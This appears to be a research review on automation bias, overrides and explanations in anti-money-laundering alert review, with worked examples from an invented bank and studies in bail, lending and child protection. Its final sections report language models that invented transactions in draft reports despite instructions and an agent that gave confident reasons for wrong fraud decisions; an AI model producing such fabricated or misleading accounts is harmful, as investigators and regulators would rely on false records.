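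Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three Dutch experiments. They gave participants a prediction about teachers' performance, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in either the first experiment, with 605 people, or the second, with 904. In the second experiment, however, they were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

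In their third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc again found no automation bias, but the effect of ethnicity was reversed. The experiment took place shortly after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, in which officials had relied on an algorithm. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more aware of such discrimination.

These experiments suggest that people do not defer to advice simply because it comes from software. They do not show that people can resist wrong advice, because every participant received advice. A bank needs a comparison between analysts who see a score and analysts who see none. Unlike analysts, the participants also had no queue of alerts to clear. The findings on stereotypes are more relevant because alert files also include customers' names and nationalities, but the change between experiments makes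 it hard to predict what analysts would do.

Snow interviewed frontline officials about similar tools for *From satisficing to artificing*. Most combined the tool with their own judgement, some avoided it, and few deferred to it. However, people who defer without noticing are unlikely to report it in an interview.

### Putting numbers on reliance

*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) and *From Text to Trust* (2025) both use two measures:

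over-reliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice

under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice

Before anyone can measure over-reliance or under-reliance on a label, somebody has to decide what the label advises. If "low" means "close this alert", the advice is wrong for 60 of the invented bank's alerts each month and right for 5,940. If analysts who see the label report 30 of the 60, they have followed wrong advice on the other 30, so their over-reliance is 50%. If they also report 297 of the 5,940 innocent customers, their under-reliance is 5%.

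If analysts who never saw the label find 48 of the 60 and close the other 12, the same formula gives them an over-reliance of 20% on advice they never received. The label's effect is the difference of 30 percentage points between these analysts and those who saw the label, which the bank could measure only with a comparison group. *From Evidence to Decision* avoids this confusion by using "agreement" for participants who did not see the software's recommendation.

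Managers can learn very little from agreement alone. Suppose the analysts report no innocent customers. Without seeing the label, they agree with it on 5,952 of the 6,000 alerts, or 99.2%. When they can see it, they agree on 5,970, or 99.5%. A manager would hardly notice the change, but missed cases have risen from 12 to 30.

A bank can also record an analyst's first judgement, show her the score and then record her final judgement. Suppose she first puts the chance that an alert is reportable at 20%, sees a score of 4% and settles on 8%. She has moved 12 of the 16 percentage points, or 75% of the way, towards the score. This method measures the score's influence on a single decision, but it may reduce that influence, because people who have just committed to an answer tend to defend it. The method also does not show whether she was right to change her estimate.

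### Experiments with laundering staff

*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* suggested that banks consider hiding the score, but nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing anti-money-laundering analysts who see a score with those who do not. The closest is a master's thesis by Bagashvili (2025), *AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, which tested language-model assistance with 52 staff at a Georgian bank.

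Each person reviewed a contract in Slovak, summarised a company from a Russian document, searched for bad press about a company and checked somebody who wanted to open an account. Half the staff had the model's help on the first and third tasks, and the other half had it on the second and fourth. With help, the average task took 13.8 minutes instead of 28.5, and accuracy rose from 78.3% to 83.9%.

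The gain in speed is large enough to be convincing, at least for tasks that involve foreign languages. The gain in accuracy is less certain, because the statistical test treated two pairs of results from each person as if they came from different people. Bagashvili did not plant any wrong advice, so the experiment cannot show whether staff would have caught it.

Two of Bagashvili's correlations bear on reliance. Staff who took longer over a task with the model tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.44), while the link was weaker in manual work (0.16). Perhaps the slower staff checked the model's output, though differences between the tasks could also explain it. Satisfaction was correlated with accuracy in manual work (0.35), but barely when staff used the model (0.09). If larger studies confirmed this difference, it would mean that staff using the model had lost some of their sense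 of when they had done a task well. With only 52 people, this difference could easily be due to chance.

Anti-money-laundering analysts also respond to pressures unrelated to software. *Interaction effects of professional commitment, customer risk, independent pressure and money laundering* (2021) describes an experiment in which Malaysian bank analysts' judgements of laundering risk depended partly on their commitment to the profession and on pressure on their independence. An analyst who quickly closes alerts labelled low may therefore be responding to a manager's targets rather than to the label.

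A more direct test of wrong advice comes from outside banking. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compares unaided raters with raters who had various kinds of help from a model. When the model was wrong, raters who saw its judgement and its confidence did significantly worse than unaided raters. The estimated effect would reduce the accuracy of a rater who is normally right 80% of the time to about 74%. Seeing the judgement alone had no statistically significant effect, but the estimate was also negative, so it may still do some harm.

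A score from 1 to 100 is like a judgement with a confidence level attached. If the invented bank's analysts reacted to scores as these raters did, they would find about 44 of the 60 low-scoring reportable alerts. That is a much smaller loss than the fall from 48 to 30, although fatigue and the rarity of real cases could make the loss larger in an alert queue.

### Showing scores to child-protection workers

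The best experiments on showing professionals a score come from American child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. The trial covered 4,681 referrals. For a randomly chosen group of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that reflected the risk of the child entering foster care within two years. They did not have to use it, but they looked at it in at least 73% of decisions.

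Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others, although the teams investigated about the same share of families in both groups and did not investigate more of the high-scoring children. Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that the score saved them effort searching through a family's history and helped them focus on recent changes. Having the score improved their decisions, even though a measure of how often they agreed with it would suggest that they had ignored it.

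The score may also have reduced a bias. Without it, workers investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after Grimon and Mills adjusted for risk. When workers had the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. This result is tentative because Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, with 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Here, supervisors who saw the score did act on it. Children with the highest predicted risk received more services and entered foster care more often, while little changed for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell. Showing the score therefore seems to have helped in both places, although decisions moved towards it only in Northampton County.

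These results support showing scores to analysts, but the social workers' job differs from theirs in important ways. The social workers in Grimon and Mills's trial knew things the model did not, including the details of the current allegation, whereas a first-level analyst may be looking at much the same payments as the model. The social workers also discussed each case in teams, so a colleague could question the score, while a first-level analyst usually decides alone. Finally, the researchers could measure harm from hospital records, which did not depend on the workers' own opinions. A bank that ran the same trial would mostly have to count STRs, which depend on its analysts' opinions.

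### When following the score is right

Analysts are right to follow a score more often when it is more accurate than they are. Suppose software is right about 90 of 100 alerts, while an analyst working alone is right about 80 and cannot tell which of the software's answers are wrong. If all mistakes are equally serious, she should follow the software every time. She will then be right 90 times, even though her over-reliance, the share of wrong advice she follows, is 100%. A colleague who rejects half of the wrong advice and a tenth of the right advice has an over-reliance of only 50%, but is right 86 times. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* therefore measures reliance against the level that would give a rational person the best payoff.

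A label can also cause automation bias in one part of the queue and still improve the overall result. Suppose a high label makes the invented bank's analysts more thorough and raises their catch rate on those alerts from 80% to 90%.

| Reportable alerts found | Labels hidden | Labels shown |
|---|---|---|
| Among 60 with a low label | 48 | 30 |
| Among 440 with a high label | 352 | 396 |
| Total | 400 | 426 |

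The analysts find 26 more reportable alerts in total, despite missing 18 that they would have found without the labels. Showing only the high labels would not prevent these misses for long, because analysts would soon realise that an alert without a label had a low score.

How closely people should follow a score also depends on what they know. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) compared methods of valuing property for tax in Senegal's capital that relied to different degrees on officials' judgement. A fully rule-based method came closer to real estate assessors' valuations than methods that combined an algorithm with officials' judgement. The researchers attribute the gap to officials' limited knowledge, not collusion.

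Tax inspectors in the same country did better than an algorithm at choosing whom to audit. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, describes an experiment in which inspectors selected half of a year's audits and a risk-scoring algorithm selected the other half. The algorithm's audits detected 47% less evasion than the inspectors' did. Inspectors were also 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the algorithm's audits, so they may have put less effort into cases they had not chosen. That would make the algorithm look worse than it was.

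Reviewing alerts is more like choosing whom to audit than like valuing a house. But a first-level analyst usually has little of a tax inspector's local knowledge, so may do best to follow a good score closely. A more experienced third-level analyst probably has more reason to depart from it.

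## When do analysts override the software, and are they right?

An override is a decision that goes against what a score implies. Hardly anyone has published figures on how often anti-money-laundering analysts override their software, let alone how often they are right to. The best evidence comes from child protection, bail, lending and tax, where researchers could see more of what happened after the decisions.

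### Three ways to go against a score

An analyst can close an alert that the software rates high-risk, escalate one it rates low-risk, or reopen one it has closed.

An analyst can close a high-scoring alert quickly by writing a comment that explains the payments. Usually nobody reads the file again unless a quality reviewer picks it or the customer turns up in another case. But closing the alert is risky for the analyst, because if the customer later proves to be a launderer, the file will show that she closed it despite the high score.

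Escalating a low-scoring alert takes more work at first. The analyst has to write up her grounds for suspicion, which a second-level analyst soon reads and may reject. Meanwhile her other alerts wait, which matters if managers count how many she finishes. But once she has escalated the case, nobody is likely to blame her for missing it.

Analysts seldom reopen an alert that software closed, because somebody needs a reason to look at it, such as a new alert on the same customer or a question from the police. The analyst then has to review it from the beginning, because the software left no comment. Reopening the alert carries little risk for the analyst, since any blame for the closure should fall on the managers who chose the threshold, but the bank may have to explain why it is reporting late.

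An organisation can make one kind of override harder than another. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate a family with one of the highest scores, but could investigate a low-scoring family without approval. A bank that required approval to close its highest-scoring alerts would get a second opinion on closures that otherwise go unchecked, but it would also give tired analysts a reason to escalate those alerts just to avoid asking for approval.

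It isn't always clear what counts as overriding a high label. Only 440 of the invented bank's 4,000 alerts labelled high are reportable. If "high" meant "report this customer", analysts who reported 80% of the reportable cases and nobody else would override the label 3,648 times, or 91% of the time. All but 88 of those overrides would be right. It makes more sense to read "high" as "look carefully", in which case an analyst who looks carefully and then closes the alert has not overridden it.

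### Reporting is the safer mistake

A bank that misses a launderer can face a fine, and the analyst who closed the alert may have to explain the decision. An analyst who files a needless report loses little more than the time spent writing it. The national FIU has to process the report, and the customer may come under suspicion, but neither is likely to complain to the analyst. *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026) cites a 2019 British review which found that firms without clear feedback tend to file reports mainly to show that they are complying.

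Suppose being blamed for a missed launderer is 1,000 times as bad for an analyst as writing a needless report. If every miss came to light, she would report any customer with more than about a 0.1% chance of deserving a report, including most of those labelled low. If only one miss in 100 came to light, her threshold would rise to about 10%, and she would close the alerts on nearly all the customers labelled low. This may be why analysts close thousands of alerts but still report defensively once a customer has attracted attention, since a miss is then much more likely to come to light.

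Researchers asked people who assess laundering risk about some of these pressures in five single-question polls in LinkedIn groups. The polls drew 1,497 participants from 109 countries, about half of them from commercial banks. The researchers then interviewed nine experienced specialists. In one poll, 54% of the 344 respondents said their organisation's policy most influences the quality of a risk decision. In another, 47% said compliance with regulation was the best basis for believing they had judged a risk correctly, and 40% said compliance with internal policy. Among people with more than ten years' experience, internal policy was the most common answer.

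Only the interviews provide evidence that people fear repercussions for independent judgement, since none of the polls asked about it. One specialist who was not fully convinced that a transaction was genuine would report it, even if it had no direct link to laundering, to "be on the safer side with the regulators". All nine specialists believed in reporting any transaction they did not fully understand, and some reported customers who had given a satisfactory explanation. Another specialist, when deciding not to report, always left a document listing every check on the customer's file.

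The polls are a rough guide at best, because participants were self-selected, no question drew more than 576 answers, and none of the questions were about scores. People may also be right to rely on their organisation's framework if it is good. But the interviews provide insiders' accounts of defensive reporting, which are rare.

A score can change how much blame an analyst expects. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received a software recommendation in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges who follow a recommendation are blamed less if the defendant later offends. If analysts respond in the same way, they would expect less blame for closing an alert with a low score and more for closing one with a high score, so the software would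 reduce defensive reporting among low-scoring customers and increase it among high-scoring ones.

Some evidence for the first of these effects comes from child protection, where agencies also have reason to fear a missed case more than a needless investigation. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) studied an American county whose computer system could display a risk score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. With the score available, teams investigated fewer low-risk families, while decisions about higher-risk families did not change. The effect was small and faded over time. It could have come from the information in the score as much as from the protection from blame that the score gave.

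Scrutiny can change how often people override the software without improving their decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Rates of misconduct by defendants awaiting trial barely changed, and the judges returned to their usual habits soon after the vote. Similarly, after a scandal, a bank's analysts might stop closing high-scoring alerts for a while without finding more launderers.

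### What an override rate leaves out

A bank seldom learns whether customers it didn't pursue had done anything wrong, a problem known as selective labels. The two main kinds of override are escalating a low-scoring alert and closing a high-scoring one. A colleague checks the analyst's judgement when she escalates an alert, but when she closes one, the bank records the customer as innocent and so treats her own decision as evidence that she was right.

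The data that Goldar and colleagues used show how one-sided such records can be. The Norwegian insurer Fremtind settles 99.9% of claims without investigation and treats them as legitimate. The researchers had about 2.5 million such claims and 148 that the insurer had refused and reported to the authorities on suspicion of laundering. Their best model placed nearly two-thirds of the reported claims among the 2 to 6% of claims it ranked as most suspicious. Any other high-ranking claim counted as a false alarm, even if it involved laundering that nobody had investigated. If staff had been overriding this model, every decision to let a high-ranking claim through would have looked correct in the records.

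Now suppose that analysts at the invented bank read the 6,000 alerts labelled low and escalate 200 of them, of which 30 prove reportable.

| Alerts labelled low | Reportable | Not reportable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Closed | 30 | 5,770 | 5,800 |
| Total | 60 | 5,940 | 6,000 |

In the top row, 15% of the analysts' 200 overrides were correct, compared with a base rate of 1%. The analysts found 30 of the 60 reportable alerts this way, whereas 200 alerts picked at random would have included only about two. The 85% error rate therefore doesn't show that analysts should trust the software more.

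Beating chance is a low standard, though, because the software could also have picked 200 more alerts. Suppose the 200 with the highest scores in this group included eight reportable ones. The analysts found 30, so they must have noticed something that the score did not reflect. If they had found only five, they would still have beaten chance, but the bank would have done better to lower the threshold and escalate the 200 highest-scoring alerts instead.

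The savings from overrides also have to cover the cost of reviewing the alerts. At a cost of €5,000 per missed launderer, finding 30 saves the bank €150,000. Reading all 6,000 alerts costs €120,000, and if a second-level review costs €100, checking the 200 escalations adds €20,000. The bank comes out €10,000 ahead. If analysts found only 15 launderers, it would lose €65,000.

In practice the bank would see only the top row of the table, so it would not know that 30 reportable alerts remained among the 5,800 its analysts closed. It would learn even less from the 3.3% override rate, because a team that escalated 200 alerts at random would have the same rate.

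A study of bail decisions in an American city found that good and bad decision-makers can have similar override rates. Software recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). This study also faced selective labels, because nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court or committed another crime if released.

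Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, dealt with this problem by studying cases that reached judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers used the behaviour of people whom lenient judges released to estimate how those whom strict judges detained would have behaved, and extrapolated to the defendants whom hardly any judge released. They then compared each judge with the software at the same overall release rate, so that a judge did not look worse just for being lenient.

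When they overrode the software, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than if the software had decided alone. The better and worse judges overrode the software about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper.

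A bank could try the same method if it assigns alerts to analysts at random and some analysts escalate far more than others. But it would have no records as independent as the court and arrest records the researchers used.

### When the score is plainly wrong

Software faults give researchers a rare chance to see whether people notice a bad score. In Allegheny County, hotline staff began seeing a score from 1 to 20 in August 2016. A fault set some of the score's inputs to zero, so some families received the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared them with the ones staff had seen.

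Staff were good at catching scores that were too low. Among families shown a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. Of the families investigated in this range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose scores were too low and 15% of the others, which suggests that staff were right to investigate the first group more often. The case-opening figures cover only families that staff chose to investigate, so they do not show how many families staff wrongly turned away.

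Staff were worse at catching scores that were too high. The highest scores carried a "mandatory" label, which meant staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate the family. Staff followed the label less often when it was a mistake, but they still investigated 57% of those families, compared with 66% of all families with the label.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the successful overrides partly to staff having the details of the phone call and being able to look up the correct records in the county's own system. Staff had also learned the job before the score existed, and the researchers question whether people hired later would do as well. This matters for banks whose first-level analysts are often new graduates.

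A missing fact is also easier to notice than a bad formula. If the café owner's score is low because the bank's model received no data on her three other companies, an analyst can find them in the company register. If the model had the right data but weighted it wrongly, the analyst would see nothing unusual in the file. The Allegheny study is therefore good evidence that people can catch faulty data, but weaker evidence that they can catch a model's ordinary mistakes.

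### What the good overriders knew

The bail judges who improved on the software seem to have used relevant information that it lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also gave too much weight to details like an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases. An analyst might react similarly after learning that a colleague had missed a money launderer.

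The better and worse judges did not differ in years of experience, but the better ones were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. This finding is awkward for financial intelligence, which recruits many of its senior analysts from the police, although it comes from judges in a single city.

Experience may not help much with laundering cases either. Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *The anti-money laundering risk assessment*, asked specialists and novices to judge real transactions, some of which had led to convictions. The novices were right slightly more often. Both groups preferred false alarms to misses, and both were overconfident, the specialists slightly more so. People who are too sure of their own judgement will probably override good scores too often, although participants in this study had no scores to override.

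Research on lending gives more detail on when overrides help. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese company where software recommends whether to lend, how much and on what terms. A loan officer then decides after a half-hour online meeting with the applicant. The researchers estimated what each approved loan would have earned on the software's terms. The officers' decisions earned more in 52% of cases, but because of some large losses, their average earnings were lower than the software's by about 0.5% of the loan.

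Officers had approved 61% of these loans against the software's advice. The study leaves out the applications they refused, so this figure is not an override rate. The company had also brought officers back because the software was rejecting too many people, so overriding it was part of their job. Only approved loans can be repaid or default, so nobody can tell whether officers were right to refuse applicants the software would have accepted.

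Officers added more value when their notes contained information the software could not easily use, such as a borrower's standing with suppliers, a son's willingness to help pay the interest, or the story behind a lawsuit. They did worse when they had a personal connection to the borrower, had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, or decided late on a Friday, when weekly targets were due. They also did worse with unfamiliar industries and at the busiest hours. Complexity and fatigue together explained more of the variation in results than the additional information did.

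In July 2024 the company began explicitly counting defaults when it assessed its officers. The information they added then became more valuable, and most of the problems with targets and connections shrank, but complexity and fatigue did more harm than before. A bank that rewarded analysts for the quality of their escalations might see the same changes, and would probably need to give them more time.

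Two experiments support giving lenders some freedom to override software. Costello, Down and Mehta randomly varied how far 428 lenders could depart from a software-generated credit assessment. According to Chen and colleagues, more freedom reduced credit risk on average, especially for private firms without social media accounts, about which the software presumably had less data. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the software's recommendations. Both experiments studied lenders, who eventually learn which borrowers repaid, rather than people looking for crime.

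Restaurant inspectors did worse than the algorithms they overrode. *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022) compared restaurants chosen by inspectors with those chosen by two algorithms, one of which simply averaged each restaurant's past violations. The algorithms' choices had over 50% more violations, but inspectors were only half as likely to visit them as their own choices. Glaeser and colleagues found little sign that inspectors had good reasons for this, such as saving travel time or dealing with more serious violations first. Algorithm aversion is also an unlikely cause, because the department had not told inspectors that an algorithm made the recommendations. Inspectors seem to have trusted their own rules of thumb about which restaurants were dirty.

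Senegal's tax inspectors, by contrast, chose better audits than an algorithm did. Before the experiment, Bachas (2018) noted in *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity* that discretion lets inspectors use informal knowledge but leaves room for misjudgement, bias and corruption. The algorithm did not reduce corruption, and Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning model would have increased detected evasion only moderately. The size of the inspectors' advantage is uncertain, because in an earlier version of the paper Bachas and colleagues put the algorithm's shortfall in detected evasion at 89%, almost twice the current figure.

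First-level analysts at a bank usually lack the informal knowledge that tax inspectors have, but analysts can get it by asking the right person. Suppose the café owner's alert scores low because cafés take cash, and a second-level analyst learns from the local branch that the café has been closed for building work since March. No payment record contains that fact, so it is a good reason to override the score, unlike a feeling that the furniture importer has an odd name.

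## Do explanations and machine-written summaries improve analysts' decisions?

To override a score for a good reason, an analyst has to know what the score already takes into account. Some banks show analysts which facts about the customer raised or lowered it. Others use a language model to turn those facts into prose, search for more evidence or draft the suspicious transaction report. Analysts generally like this help, and some of it probably saves them time. There is much less evidence that it improves their decisions. The closest experiments, in card fraud, found no clear benefit from adding explanations to the score.

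### What moved the score

Feature attribution divides a score among the model's inputs. Suppose a model rates alerts from 0 to 100 using only two inputs, a customer's cash deposits and transfers abroad. The average alert scores 5, and the café owner's scores 15. Her score would be 8 if the model used only her deposits and 6 if it used only her transfers.

Adding the deposits first raises the score by 3 points (8 − 5), and adding them after the transfers raises it by 9 (15 − 6), so their contribution is the average, 6 points. The transfers add either 1 point or 7, which averages to 4. The starting score of 5 plus these two contributions makes 15. SHAP, the standard method, averages each input's contribution in the same way over every possible order of the inputs. OCBC's money-mule model has 280 inputs, and the bank keeps the ten with the largest contributions for each customer.

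The analyst sees "cash deposits +6, transfers abroad +4". This describes the model accurately but is easy to misread. If she learns that the transfers paid the importer for the café's new chairs, she might subtract 4 points, lowering the alert's score to 11. But the model responded mainly to the combination of deposits and transfers, and without the transfers it would have scored the alert at about 8.

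Even if she reads the list correctly, she learns about the model and not about the customer. The model may add points for transfers abroad because earlier analysts reported many customers who made them, and the list will describe the model accurately even if those analysts were wrong. The list also can't include anything the model has no data on, such as the building work at the café.

The list is most useful when it points the analyst to something in the file she would have missed. The café owner's alert came from a rule about cash, so an analyst in a hurry might never open the outgoing payments. The entry "transfers abroad +4" gives her a reason to look. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimates how large this kind of benefit could have been in an experiment where people used AI advice to judge whether texts were deceptive. Explanations, used as well as possible, could have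 raised accuracy by roughly 10 to 15% over the AI's prediction alone, mostly by helping people use information in the text itself. Participants did improve when they saw explanations, but they also improved when the software highlighted words at random, so the improvement does not prove that the content of the explanations helped.

### The same three fraud analysts, twice

Two experiments from the early 2020s tested explanations on professional fraud analysts at a large online retailer. The retailer's model scored each purchase from 0 to 1,000. Software approved purchases that scored below 500 and refused those above 617, and analysts decided the uncertain ones in between. Researchers from the software company Feedzai worked on both studies, so a bias in favour of such tools is unlikely to explain the unflattering results.

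Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three experienced analysts 1,300 past purchases, half of them fraudulent. For the first 200, the analysts saw only the details of the purchase. For the next 200 they also saw the model's score, and for the remaining 900 they saw the score with an explanation. Each explanation listed the six inputs that moved the score most, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. Three different methods each produced the explanations for 300 purchases.

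*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports a more realistic test with the same analysts. Only 15% of the purchases were fraudulent, the same rate as among those the analysts normally reviewed, and the analysts could escalate a purchase to a senior colleague. They reviewed 500 purchases in each of seven conditions. Two conditions used fake explanations, one listing randomly chosen inputs and the other listing irrelevant facts, such as the last two digits of an IP address.

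| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With SHAP explanation | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter explanation | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| With LIME explanation | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
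| With random explanation | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant explanation | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the first experiment, analysts were most accurate without the model's help. Seeing its score made them about 15 seconds faster but cut their accuracy to 51%, about the same as tossing a coin. Explanations seemed to recover much of the loss, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

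In the second experiment, the score raised accuracy instead. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the artificial fraud rate in the earlier study had confused the analysts, who were used to seeing far fewer frauds. But accuracy is a poor measure here too, because an analyst who approved every purchase would have been right 85% of the time, which is higher than the analysts' accuracy in any condition.

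The researchers therefore gave more weight to lost revenue, counting a missed fraud as costing three times the purchase price and a wrongly refused sale as 0.8 times the price. On this measure, the score made no significant difference, because analysts who saw it refused fewer honest customers but caught no more fraud.

Most of the gain in speed came from fewer escalations. The researchers added ten minutes to the decision time whenever an analyst escalated a purchase, and escalations fell from 5.9% to 2.2% when analysts had the score, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Fewer escalations suit a shop that wants quick decisions, but at a bank they could mean that fewer suspicious customers reach a second-level analyst.

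None of the real explanations significantly improved any measure of the analysts' decisions, and overall they slowed the analysts down. Fake explanations did about as well as real ones, even though the analysts gave them low ratings. Yet the analysts reported being sure of 27 to 36% of their decisions with real explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone and 12% with neither a score nor an explanation. A bank will therefore learn little about whether explanations improve decisions by asking its analysts.

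These results come from only three analysts, though they were the retailer's entire team. Each condition in the second study included only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score and 38 to 41% with real explanations, a drop that could be chance or real harm. In both experiments, the analysts started without the score and saw explanations later, so practice may explain some of the score's apparent benefit, but it can't explain why they became slower when they started to see explanations.

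*How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026) tracked the eye movements of professional analysts who look for connections between crimes, to see how they use explanations. The analysts paid attention to the features behind the AI's suggestions, but also often checked the suggestions with their traditional methods, such as a table of offenders' behaviour. This checking is encouraging, although analysts may check more in a study than they would on a busy day at work.

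### Why laundering might be different

Cardholders usually dispute fraudulent payments, so researchers can check analysts' decisions against those disputes. The analysts at the retailer normally received feedback on their mistakes. They told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they would trust explanations more if they knew how accurate earlier ones had been. A bank could hardly give its analysts that information for closed laundering alerts, so an analyst misled by an explanation might go on trusting it for years.

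Explanations may also help more in laundering cases than in fraud cases. The fraud analysts decided in about a minute, with most of the evidence on one screen, so an explanation could save them little searching. A laundering file may include hundreds of payments, so an explanation that shows an analyst where to start could save much more time. The retailer's analysts also saw only the purchases the model was least certain about, whereas a bank that ranks its alerts shows analysts the most certain ones first. Both differences make it risky to assume that the fraud results apply to laundering, though neither shows that explanations improve decisions about laundering.

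### Turning the numbers into prose

OCBC first showed its analysts SHAP contributions as charts, which they found slow to read, partly because they had to know how the model defined its inputs. According to *Detection, Attribution, Narration*, the bank then had a language model turn the ten largest contributions into a short list of red flags, with a reason for each. Analysts said this helped them judge whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation. They also began to watch some customers for a few weeks when their behaviour was suspicious but their payments were small, instead of dismissing their alerts as low-priority.

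The share of alerts that analysts confirmed rose from 61% to 89% in the system's first month, but the bank tested the new detector and the narratives as a package against the old rules, so the narratives' own effect is unknown. Most of the rise probably came from the detector, because narratives cannot change which customers appear in the queue. To produce the whole rise, the narratives would have had to persuade the three analysts to confirm an extra 28 customers in every 100 they reviewed. Even a small effect on the analysts' verdicts would matter, though, because those verdicts also train the next model.

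The narratives were also one-sided. The bank instructed the language model to look for red flags that explained the customer's risk score, so an innocent customer with a high score would get a list of red flags too. One published narrative, about a customer whom an analyst confirmed as a mule, includes the statement that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggests that the customer may be misusing established accounts. The 32 years are probably the customer's age, the model's most influential input. The same narrative treats a recently opened account as a red flag, so this kind of reasoning can make both old and new accounts look suspicious.

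Before choosing a language model, the bank had evaluators compare narratives written by three models for 20 alerts, without knowing which model had written each one. The winning model scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy but only 2.9 for completeness. The most common errors across the three models included overstating contributions, sometimes tenfold, and misreading the ratio of incoming to outgoing money. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the test could not show how the models would describe innocent customers.

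### Agents that investigate

In an investigation agent, the language model also chooses what to look up. *AMLBench* (2026), a test of agents that trace illicit funds on blockchains, describes the usual loop. The agent starts with a few clues and a time window. In each round, the model chooses one or more searches, the software runs them, and the results join the history that the model receives in the next round. This continues until the model submits its findings. If the history leaves out an important transfer, the model chooses every later search without that information.

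A search that finds nothing can be especially misleading. An agent might search a foreign company register for the furniture importer under a slightly wrong spelling, get no result, and report no adverse information. The analyst would then take the failed search as a sign that the importer is legitimate.

Agents that sort cybersecurity alerts make this kind of mistake. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compares five existing approaches on 1,247 alerts, including 225 real attacks. Agents that had retrieved no records often dismissed real attacks. At least one search returned nothing in 97 to 208 of the 225 attack investigations, depending on the approach. The researchers built a system that never reached a decision on an attack without retrieving some records. It missed only seven attacks, so better design can fix much of the problem. A bank could start by making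 its agents distinguish "searched and found nothing" from "could not search".

A language model that reviews uncertain cases can also make worse decisions than the score it is meant to improve on. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, an agent reviewed simulated payments that a conventional model had scored as uncertain. The agent classified 65.0% of them correctly, compared with 71.7% for a threshold applied to the score. When the two disagreed, the agent was wrong most of the time, but it gave a coherent reason every time, so an analyst could not have used the quality of its reasoning to tell its good decisions from its bad ones.

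An efficient investigation can also mislead analysts by leaving out evidence against its conclusion. In *FAA Framework* (2025), a language model investigated card fraud alerts in about seven steps, and 72 to 83% of the steps supported its final decision. Some of the others were unnecessary, but some may have turned up relevant evidence against the decision. If developers trained the model to take only supporting steps, it would finish sooner but give the analyst a more one-sided file.

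### How much time do drafts save?

*Co-Investigator AI* describes a first attempt to draft STRs directly from case data with general-purpose language models. This worked fairly well for simple cases. In complicated ones, the models invented interactions and transactions even when told not to add anything, and the time investigators spent checking and correcting the drafts cancelled out the time saved.

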